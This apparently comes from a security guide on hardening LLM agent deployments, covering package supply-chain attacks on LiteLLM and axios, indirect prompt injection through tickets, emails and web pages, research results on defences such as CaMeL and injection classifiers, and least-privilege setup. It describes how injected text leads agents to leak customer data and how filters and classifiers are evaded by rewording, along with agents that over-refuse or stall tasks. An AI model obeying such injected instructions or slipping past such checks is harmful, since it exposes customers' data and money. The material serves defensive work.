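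The type check rejects missing values, lists and text such as "19". The tool therefore has to send its argument as JSON in the request body, because a value in a URL arrives as text. A schema on the agent's side could enforce the same rule, but a program that contacts the flow directly bypasses it. The range check rejects both the 66 and the 40.

A suitable rate limit depends on the equipment. An example in Node-RED's guide allows ten requests a second, which keeps the server from running out of memory but would permit 36,000 temperature changes an hour. The code above refuses extra requests and gives the agent a reason. The Delay node is a poor substitute because its usual rate-limiting mode spreads messages out over time, so a burst of ten setpoints could reach the heater one after another, long after they are relevant.

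Node-RED keeps `lastChange` in memory by default, so a restart resets the ten-minute limit. The limit can also delay a correction. If the agent has just set 22 degrees by mistake, an employee who asks it for 16 has to wait ten minutes. The developer could exempt reductions or give staff a separate switch.

The checks work only if every route to the heater passes through them. A dashboard slider or a night timer wired directly to the controller would bypass them. In version 5.0 a function node can call another part of a flow and wait for the result, so the developer could move the type, range and rate checks to one place that the agent, the slider and the timer all use. The developer would still need to check the caller separately on each route.

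Some harm is still possible within the limits. The agent could keep the room at 22 degrees all winter, or switch between 5 and 22 every ten minutes. Node-RED could also crash while the heater is on, and then no code in the flow can turn it off. A fire can't be undone, so the heater needs a thermostat or cut-out that works without Node-RED. A qualified person should set its limit, which neither the flow nor the agent should be able to change.

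Access controls on the tool can reduce the number of callers. O'Leary writes in *Articles by Nick O'Leary* that version 2.26 of FlowFuse's platform gives teams finer control over who can use the tools that MCP nodes offer. The range and rate checks are still necessary, because a caller with permission can send a bad number.

All of this assumes that the model can call the flow but not edit it. FlowFuse also offers an assistant that builds flows from a description by adding tabs, connecting nodes and setting their properties. It could help the developer write the heater checks on a test server. On the Raspberry Pi that runs the heater, a model with the same powers could raise the limit from 22 to 40 or connect the tool directly to the controller. The shop should therefore keep the editing tools and their credentials away from the agent that reads its email.

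## The LiteLLM compromise: attacks through installed packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many agent programs depend on. Both versions were designed to collect keys from the machines that ran them. Like an installed Node-RED node, the package had the permissions of the program that loaded it, so the attackers did not need a flaw in their victims' own code.

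### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

Model providers expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM converts between them, so the shop could move its ticket agent to another provider without rewriting it. Developers can use LiteLLM as a library inside an application or run it as a gateway, a separate server that connects all of a company's applications to their models. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that a gateway stores the keys for every provider the company uses, controls who may use it, and tracks the cost.

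An attacker who controls the gateway therefore gets all those keys at once. The library carries a similar risk because it runs in the same process as the agent, and the shop's agent also has logins for the order database and the payment service. According to Trend Micro, the attackers reached LiteLLM through other developer tools and were not specifically targeting AI software.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing token

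The attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's program for checking software for known vulnerabilities. According to Aqua's timeline, as reported by TechNadu (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions, the service that runs its automated builds, in late February and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) notes that an attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials.

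On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in other projects' builds on GitHub. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code. Anyone with enough access can move it, so a project that requested an old version by its tag could receive the attackers' code. According to GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the malicious release was available for about three hours and the redirected tags for about 12 hours.

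LiteLLM ran Trivy, a security scanner, in its build system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three mistakes that made this dangerous: the build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the token for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The attackers then uploaded their own packages to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub.

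Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say this is their current understanding of the cause. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with identifying the link between LiteLLM's build system and the Trivy attack.

### What the two versions did

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the malicious versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. In 1.82.7, the attackers' code was in the file that runs the gateway and ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files whenever it starts, so the code ran even if a program never used LiteLLM.

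The code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the SSH keys used for remote logins. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, which LiteLLM does not own. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the code also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, and could install a backdoor that downloaded more programs.

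LiteLLM states that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI, the package registry, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's download figures also make 40 minutes implausible. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. The longer window in LiteLLM's own advice, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, is the safer range for a team checking its records.

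The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image. The image pins its package versions, so it did not include the new releases.

### Confirmed victims and larger estimates

The number of victims cannot be inferred from the 119,000 downloads, for the same reasons as with LangChain's download total. In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations.

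These are matches in stolen data, and the named companies have not necessarily confirmed a break-in. A company's domain might appear because a supplier's build server held a password for one of the company's systems. 24 Kanal's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also attributes a count of 434,000 affected build pipelines to the two firms. That is more than three times PyPI's download count, so the figure may include other parts of the campaign or count something different. The researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys still worked almost five months after the attack, so the archive is still dangerous.

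Fewer cases have been confirmed. Aqua Security and LiteLLM acknowledged that attackers had published malicious releases of their software. Attackers also published malicious releases of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, on 27 March. Datadog Security Labs attributes the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks to the same group, TeamPCP.

### How a project gets a package it never asked for

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malware while testing a Model Context Protocol plugin for the code editor Cursor, according to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026). The plugin automatically installed LiteLLM. His computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to the new package.

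LiteLLM was a transitive dependency, a package that a project receives because something else in the project needs it. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists nine projects that depend on LiteLLM directly, including the agent framework CrewAI and DSPy, a library for building programs from model calls. Suppose the shop adds a small package that sorts tickets by urgency, and its author built it with DSPy:

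```text
ticket-agent
├── langchain
└── ticket-sorter
    └── dspy
        └── litellm
```

The shop's own list of requirements includes only `langchain` and `ticket-sorter`. When the shop rebuilds its server, the installer reads each package's requirements in turn. If DSPy accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, the installer normally picks the newest one. For a short time on 24 March, that version was malicious. A search of the shop's code for "litellm" would find nothing, so the team has to search the complete list of installed packages, including those in old server images.

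### Which precautions would have stopped the March attack

| Precaution | Who applies it | Effect in March |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions for every package | The shop | Stops the attack unless the shop updates during the window |
| Hash checks | The shop | Add little to exact versions |
| Three-day wait before using new releases | The shop | Stops the attack |
| Trusted publishing, with no stored token | LiteLLM | Blocks the direct upload to PyPI |
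| Separate credentials for each build step | LiteLLM | Keeps the publishing token away from Trivy |

Pinning a package means fixing its exact version. If the shop pinned only `langchain` and `ticket-sorter`, it could still receive a new LiteLLM through DSPy. The shop needs a lock file, which records the version of every package in the dependency tree. LiteLLM could also have protected itself and everyone who depends on it by pinning Trivy to a safe release.

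A lock file should also record a hash of each package so that the installer can reject a download that does not match. In March, this would have added little protection, because the attackers used new version numbers and left the old packages alone. A lock file created during the attack would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and later checks would have accepted that package. Hashes are more useful for Trivy's tags, because the attackers changed the code behind existing version names. PyPI advises developers to identify code in build workflows by its commit hash, which always refers to the same code.

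A cooldown makes the installer ignore very recent releases. The three days PyPI gives as an example would easily have been long enough in March. But a cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. McMahon noticed the LiteLLM malware because his computer ran out of memory, and quieter malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. A cooldown would also have kept Trivy 0.69.4 out of LiteLLM's build, but an age check might have missed the redirected tags because their version names were old.

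Trusted publishing replaces the permanent PyPI token with a short-lived one that PyPI issues to an approved build workflow. With it, the malicious scanner would have found no permanent PyPI token to steal. LiteLLM could not simply have switched it on, because the project used CircleCI, a build service that PyPI does not list as supporting trusted publishing. LiteLLM later moved publishing to GitHub Actions.

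LiteLLM could have used separate credentials for each step, so that Trivy ran without access to the publishing token. The shop can similarly keep production passwords off the server that builds its agent, so that a malicious package that runs during the build cannot steal them there. This only limits the damage, because the same package could still steal the agent's real credentials when the agent starts.

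### The October attack on a protected release system

LiteLLM adopted several of these precautions after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company had introduced trusted publishing, signed its Docker images and restricted releases to one account tied to an office laptop. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October, this time by gaining control of the approved release process.

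LiteLLM first blamed login tokens in its logs, but an analysis two days later gave a different cause. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), somebody at LiteLLM had put the master key for an experimental platform in a public code repository in May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. In October, an attacker used it to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and from there the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule that week so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

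LiteLLM's own system had signed this release, so checking the signature could not reveal that it was malicious. There was a clue in the build records, which listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real project, `BerriAI/litellm`.

Pinned versions and a three-day wait would have protected users again. PyPI offered the package for less than two hours, but it received about 49,000 downloads. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, but this did not help people whose installers took the new version immediately. Docker users were also at risk in October, when anyone who downloaded the image under a general tag such as `latest` or `main-stable` during the attack got the malicious build. Help Net Security reports that about four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing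 stolen Amazon cloud keys to see whether they gave access to AI models.

### The axios compromise

A week after the March attack on LiteLLM, attackers compromised axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group, and reports that the malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, were online for about three hours. Both versions installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. Node-RED and n8n install community nodes from npm, the registry that also distributes axios, so a node that depended on axios could have brought a malicious version onto a server.

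The attackers got in by deceiving Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account in which they posed as the founder of a real company. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) adds that they used a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, and gained access to Saayman's computer.

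The attackers barely changed axios itself. Endor Labs found that they had added one dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, which axios never used and whose only purpose was to run a script during installation. A lock file with the older axios version or a three-day wait before installing new releases would have kept it out. Blocking installation scripts would also have stopped the script, but it does not help against code that runs when Python starts, as the malicious code in LiteLLM did.

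Axios already had trusted publishing, but its maintainers had left a permanent token in place. UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon* explains that npm uses the token when both are available. Adopting trusted publishing therefore protects a project only if its maintainers also revoke the old tokens. The attackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and, according to Datadog Security Labs, deleted warnings from other users. The absence of warnings on a project page is therefore poor evidence that a new release is safe.

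### When a pinned version has a flaw

In March, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, after checking 1.82.6 for malicious code and comparing it with the source on GitHub. But LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in how the gateway checks API keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A team that pinned 1.82.6 and forgot to update it would have had a version free of malware but open to SQL injection. The flaw was also in 1.83.0, the clean release that followed the March attack.

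A waiting period creates the same conflict over a shorter time. A three-day wait would have been too long for Langflow's public-flow flaw, which attackers exploited within 20 hours. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose package updates, skip the wait for security fixes by default. The shop should make this exception only when an independent vulnerability database lists the fix, because an attacker who controls a maintainer's account could describe malware as an urgent update. It can then update only that package and test the agent on a server without production keys.

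LiteLLM plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry first, so that organisations with access can update before attackers can study the published patch. Everyone else would run the vulnerable version for longer without knowing about the flaw.

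## Prompt injection through tools that work as designed

An indirect prompt injection in a single ticket can make a shop's agent leak customers' addresses, even if the shop installs every security update on time. The agent makes only tool calls that its permissions allow, so there is no flaw for a vendor to patch.

### Private data, outside text and an outgoing channel

Suppose the ticket agent can look up any order, reads whatever customers submit, and answers by email. An attacker submits a ticket with instructions to collect recent customers' addresses and send them to an outside mailbox. If the model follows the instructions, LangChain runs a database lookup and sends an email. The database and mail server accept these requests because the agent routinely looks up orders and emails people outside the shop.

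The LangChain and LangGraph updates would not stop this, because they keep stored data from turning into trusted objects or running code, and here the ticket remains ordinary text. A sandbox doesn't help if it lets the agent send email. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an injected instruction can then make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

The theft requires an agent that can read private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. A stranger cannot steal orders that the agent has no access to, or give instructions to an agent that reads only what staff write. An email assistant has all three abilities from the start. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, asks what happens when a stranger emails such an assistant and tells it to forward all the user's mail.

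Developers can easily overlook an outgoing channel. A tool that fetches web pages can leak data in the URLs it requests, and an agent's reply to a ticket goes to whoever wrote the ticket. Closing these channels prevents data theft but not other harmful actions. An attacker can still get an undeserved refund without any private data if the agent reads outside text and has a tool that moves money.

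### Protective instructions in a small LangGraph agent

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to obey such text. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, using a LangGraph agent with a locally run Mistral model. They gave the agent a tool that reads web pages and asked it to summarise a page with an instruction hidden in an invisible element. The instruction told the agent either to change its behaviour, for example by imitating a duck, or to take on another role, such as a sports analyst.

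They ran each attack 50 times without protection and 50 times with each of four protective versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model:

| Protective instruction | Attacks that changed behaviour | Attacks that changed the role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| What the agent must not do | 100% | 94% |
| The same, plus a step for how to respond | 4% | 0% |
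| A warning to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| A strict definition of the agent's role | 0% | 36% |

Prohibitions alone made almost no difference, but adding a response step stopped nearly every attack. Fifty runs are enough to establish that difference for this model and this page, but not to show that the role attack never works against the response step. An attack that succeeds 6% of the time would still fail in all 50 runs in about one test out of 20.

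It is even less certain whether the result would hold with another model or another attack. Qiao and colleagues give the model as "Mistral 0.9.5", which looks like a version number of Ollama, the program that ran it, so readers cannot tell which Mistral model they used. They give no figures for attacks rewritten to get around the response step. Their attacks also changed only how the agent talked, for example by making it quack, and an agent that follows such instructions might still refuse to send out a customer's address by email.

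In another test, the researchers gave the agent a secret code and told it not to reveal it. They added protection in three phases and ran each attack five times per phase. The agent never revealed the code when asked directly, but asking for its previous prompt worked while instructions were the code's only protection. In the third phase, a filter that dropped any reply containing the code blocked this attack. The filter missed the code in all five runs when the attacker asked for the digits in a different format. The attacks came from the user rather than a web page, so the test is better evidence about output filters than about hidden text.

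*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security test of a company's LangChain support assistant in which system prompt instructions also failed to keep internal data private.

### Attack success and completed tasks on other models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it, since users tend to read only that reply.

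The participants made 271,588 different attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, about one attempt in 200 succeeds, and a public ticket form may well accept 200 tickets. However, the participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

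A test of prompt injection should also measure how well the agent does ordinary work, because an agent that refuses every task is safe from injection but useless. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, simulates a bank, a workplace, a travel service and the chat program Slack. According to *SecOPD* (2026), it has 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. It records separately whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it achieves the attacker's goal, so one run can count as a success for both.

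AgentDojo's own attacks use fixed wording, and a defence can score well by blocking that wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model write new attacks over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. They used 389 pairings from the banking, Slack and travel tasks. In this selection of their results, the first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the second is the success rate of the rewritten attacks:

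| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% / 52.4% | 77.2% / 8.7% | 89.5% / 16.5% | 70.2% / 1.8% |
| PIGuard, an injection classifier | 43.9% / 28.0% | 47.4% / 5.1% | 45.6% / 10.5% | 47.4% / 0.8% |
| Progent, a policy made from the request | 63.2% / 7.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 63.2% / 0.5% |
| DRIFT, a plan made from the request | 49.1% / 6.4% | 50.9% / 1.0% | 59.6% / 2.8% | 45.6% / 1.5% |
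| CaMeL, a separate reader and tracked data | 26.3% / 0.0% | 52.6% / 1.8% | 38.6% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

The choice of model mattered as much as many of the defences. Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed fewer attacks than GPT-4o-mini did with Progent. But a model can also follow few attacks because it often fails to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of another defence, reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but also that the model often put off payments when the request left out details.

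Small differences in the table mean little, because the completion figures come from only 57 user tasks, so a single task changes the result by almost two percentage points. The attack figures may be too low, because Ma and colleagues did not let their system reuse an old attack, even where the old one worked better. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against the undefended DeepSeek model 22.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the new attacks. All four models are small or fast versions, so the table does not show how their makers' strongest models would do.

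### Whether the framework makes a difference

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same university information system in two multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and tried 13 attacks on each version with the same five models. The agents rejected 52.3% of the attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI.

Nguyen and Husain think AutoGen did better because an agent that takes over a task sees the whole conversation, whereas a CrewAI manager may pass on only a summary. They did not test this explanation, and they ran each combination only once, so chance may account for part of the gap. Almost all the attacks came directly from the user. Only one hid its instructions in outside text, and it succeeded with one of the five models in AutoGen and two in CrewAI. These results are far too few to rank the frameworks.

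They also describe earlier work by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which ran identical instructions, models and tools in the same two frameworks. Unit 42 concluded that most risks came from badly scoped instructions, overly broad tool access and ordinary flaws in the tools, regardless of the framework. Neither comparison included LangChain or a visual builder. A team has little reason to expect that moving an agent to another framework will protect it from injected text.

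### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is a model that scores text for signs of an attack before the agent acts on it. The software then removes or blocks text with a high score. Classifiers are easy to add to an existing agent because they don't change how it works.

Prompt-injection detectors do well against attacks with familiar wording. *IterInject* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's optional detector cut attack success on a DeepSeek model from 32.9% to 3.3%. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on all five models, but when they rewrote the attacks, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0%.

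PIGuard also reduced the share of completed tasks by 23 to 44 percentage points, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed. PromptGuard, a more lenient classifier, reduced GPT-4o-mini's share by only 3.5 points, but the rewritten attacks still succeeded 49.4% of the time.

Qiao and colleagues put a classifier from LangChain's experimental package in front of PALChain, which runs Python that the model writes. They told the agent not to read a file of secrets, then tried four requests five times each. The classifier blocked a blunt request to send the file to an outside server. It rated a request that claimed the file was harmless as completely safe, and the agent read the file in four of the five runs. A plain request for the file also passed, but the agent never read the file. Five failures are weak evidence of safety, since an attack that works 45% of the time would fail all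 five runs about one time in 20.

The strongest objection to classifiers is that after a developer trains one on the latest attacks, the attacker can search for wording that passes the new version. According to Ma and colleagues, when Nasr and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and large computing resources, attack success rates against many published defences rose back above 90%.

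An attack may not have to look like an instruction. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker who can edit the list only has to add an item. On open-ended tasks like this, where the outside text determines the action, rewritten attacks beat PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. The 54.2% figure is rough because only 24 of the 389 pairings involved open-ended tasks. But a support agent told to "deal with this ticket" handles such tasks routinely.

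### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

An agent can also decide what it will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. If a manager asks for the delivery date of order 4471, the agent needs the order lookup tool but no payment tool. The software can then refuse any refund during that task, whatever the ticket says, without having to recognise an attack.

*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent as turning the user's request into a policy with as few permissions as possible, then checking later tool calls against it. The policy can change while the agent works. DRIFT plans the expected tool calls and also has a model judge whether the text it reads conflicts with the request. Attackers can try to fool that model. Rewriting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT on several models, though the rate never exceeded 9%.

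Progent lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points across the five models. DRIFT lowered it by 18 to 30 points for four of them but raised it slightly for the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures depend heavily on the tasks. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of those tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent.

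The drop on AgentDyn points to the main objection, which is that an agent cannot plan its actions in advance if the user asks it to follow an email or resolve a ticket. Both defences often handle such requests by allowing only tools that read, which is safe but leaves the work undone. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper of the same name that openly accepts this loss, with designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. That limit may be acceptable to a shop whose agent only answers order questions and prints labels.

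A fixed list of tools also does not protect the arguments passed to those tools. For example, the plan may be to read a ticket, look up an order and send an email. An attacker who cannot add a fourth step may still be able to change which order the agent looks up or where it sends the email.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees outside text. A second model reads the outside text, has no tools, and returns only values such as a date or an order number. An instruction hidden in a ticket can reach only the second model, which cannot send email or issue a refund.

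Zhang and colleagues propose a related separation between a long-lived agent and temporary ones. The long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and never interacts with outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that gets only the data it needs and is discarded when the task ends. A hostile flight-search result could still mislead the temporary agent, but it could not reach the rest of the user's profile or affect the next task.

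Separation does not stop an attacker from supplying a false value. For example, the reading model may return the attacker's account number where the planner expects the landlord's, and the planner's program will pay it. CaMeL adds checks on where data came from, which are meant to stop such a payment, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning them on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed.

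### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has the planning model write a short program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose a manager asks the agent to tell the customer in ticket 812 where their order is going. The program might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(812)
number = ask_reader("Which order does the customer mean?", ticket.text)
order = look_up_order(number)
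send_email(to=ticket.sender, body=order.delivery_address)
```

The planner writes these lines before anyone opens the ticket, so an instruction hidden in the ticket cannot add another line. `ask_reader` calls the second model, whose answer goes into the variable `number` and never into the planner's conversation.

An attacker can still enter another customer's order number to learn that person's address. To prevent this, CaMeL attaches a label to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label records where the value came from and who may read it. The label on the address permits only the customer who placed the order to read it. Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks the recipient against that label. The recipient is the sender of the ticket, not the customer who placed the order, so the policy blocks the email without any need to judge whether the ticket looks suspicious.

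The same policy blocks an honest customer who writes from a work address that is not on the order, so the shop has to handle that ticket another way. Refusals like this may explain some of the drop in task completion with CaMeL. The drop varied widely between tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL completed 70% of the travel tasks, the same share as without a defence. On Slack tasks, which often pass text from one person to another, completion fell from 95.2% to 42.9%.

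CaMeL also takes work to set up. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output from the result, but CaMeL's planner has to write the program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore adds a full description of the output to every tool, and treats this as a modest one-time job. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. *Evolution Under Fire* omits CaMeL from one comparison because the generic test setup could not reproduce CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies without replacing the core of the defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

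### Leaks and attacks that remain

This kind of defence protects data only where its tracking works, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks that CaMeL's tracking misses. When a program tests a secret and changes a variable as a result, CaMeL labels the variable as secret. But if the program leaves the variable unchanged, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value reveals the result of the test. The second leak is in the loop that retries blocked programs, which runs outside the tracking. Whether CaMeL blocked an attempt reveals one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. An outsider would have to influence the planner's program to use either leak, which the design makes difficult.

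Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language that tracks every value. They used a proof checker to verify that untrusted data cannot affect trusted results except where the program explicitly allows it. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Randori's developers ran the test themselves, and it covered one set of tasks. The proof about the language also does not show that an organization has written the right policy.

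ROPE, another system that tracks data, allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini completed 59.6% of tasks with ROPE, and rewritten attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time. On AgentDyn, it completed 43.3% of tasks, and 2.9% of attacks succeeded. With that model, ROPE combined task completion and security better than the other defences did. However, several of the researchers who built ROPE also wrote AutoDojo, so an independent test would be more convincing.

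Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL trusts the user's own request and does not inspect the agent's final text. If a customer's document contains a line telling staff to forward a file, the agent may repeat that line in its summary, and an employee may act on it. They suggest scanning the output, which brings back the problems of classifiers.

Labels also don't show whether a statement is true. If the shop's policy is to accept a customer's word that a kettle arrived broken, a dishonest customer can get a refund without hiding any instructions, and every value in the program will have the correct label.

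## Hardening an agent stack, worked through on one example

A shop cannot guarantee that its model will ignore planted instructions, but it can limit the damage when the model follows one, and it can limit what an intruder gets from the server. Suppose the developer runs the ticket agent and Node-RED on one rented server with mostly default settings, and anyone can open the Node-RED editor. The agent has one database account that can change every table, and it keeps the keys for the database, the model and the payment provider in its environment variables. It can refund any amount without approval, and it writes its own log.

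The steps below start with the one that probably prevents the most damage. That order is a judgement. An open editor comes at the top because it gives a stranger the whole server without any need to trick the model, while a log stops nothing until somebody acts on it. The steps assume that the shop has installed the security updates and pinned its packages. The finished system looks like this:

```text
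Public internet
  ticket form --> agent --> order database (read-only login)
                        --> refund service --> payment provider
                        --> Node-RED label flow --> courier
                        --> mail service --> customer
                        --> outgoing proxy --> model provider
Staff network
  approval page, Node-RED editor, logs
```

### Take the editors off the public internet

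The shop turns on the login for Node-RED's editor and restricts access to the staff network, which employees at home join through a virtual private network (VPN). A firewall blocks outside connections to the order database and the checkpoint database. The agent's server also needs a login in front of it, because self-hosted LangGraph has none built in. Only the ticket form stays public. The developer can check the result by scanning the server's ports from outside the shop's network.

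Attackers increasingly automate the search for unprotected services. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes criminals using AI-driven penetration-testing tools to find default or leaked passwords and misconfigured systems. The security company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such tools. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a public-facing application, a remote service, phishing or misuse of a valid account. ITPro doesn't break this down by route, so it's unclear how many incidents a closed editor would prevent.

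Anyone who steals an employee's password and gets onto the staff network can still open the editor and run commands. The main drawback is inconvenience, since staff have to connect to the VPN and the developer has to make an exception if the courier sends delivery updates to Node-RED.

### Give each tool its own narrow login

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. LangChain recommends read-only database logins that cover only the tables an agent needs. PostgreSQL can also restrict a login to particular columns:

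```sql
CREATE ROLE order_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, total)
    ON orders TO order_reader;
```

With this login, a misled model cannot change an order or read a delivery address. The agent doesn't need the addresses, because it can send Node-RED an order number and the label flow can look up the address with a separate login. The refund tool gets a credential that can only request refunds, and the label tool gets a token that only the label flow accepts.

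Credentials should also expire. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA, the NSA, the UK's NCSC and agencies in Canada and New Zealand, recommends credentials that last only as long as the job. Some of the keys stolen through LiteLLM still worked almost five months later, which short-lived credentials would have prevented.

The shop now has several logins to create, renew and revoke, and the agent stops working if one fails to renew. The `order_reader` login can still read the status and total of every customer's orders.

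### Check the customer's rights on every call

A customer who asks about somebody else's order should get nothing, whatever the model has agreed to. The order-lookup tool can enforce this itself:

```python
@tool
def look_up_order(order_id: int, runtime: ToolRuntime[Caller]) -> str:
    """Give the status and total of an order."""
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != runtime.context.customer_id:
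        return "This customer has no such order"
    return f"{order.status}, {order.total} euros"
```

The model supplies `order_id`, while the application supplies `runtime`, a LangChain parameter hidden from the model, and fills in the customer's identity from the login session. The tool returns the same response for a missing order and for another customer's order, so an attacker cannot use it to find out which order numbers exist.

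The permission check has to run on every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a support-ticket agent whose owner grants it broad access at start-up and never checks that access again. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the stored permissions to call account functions, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

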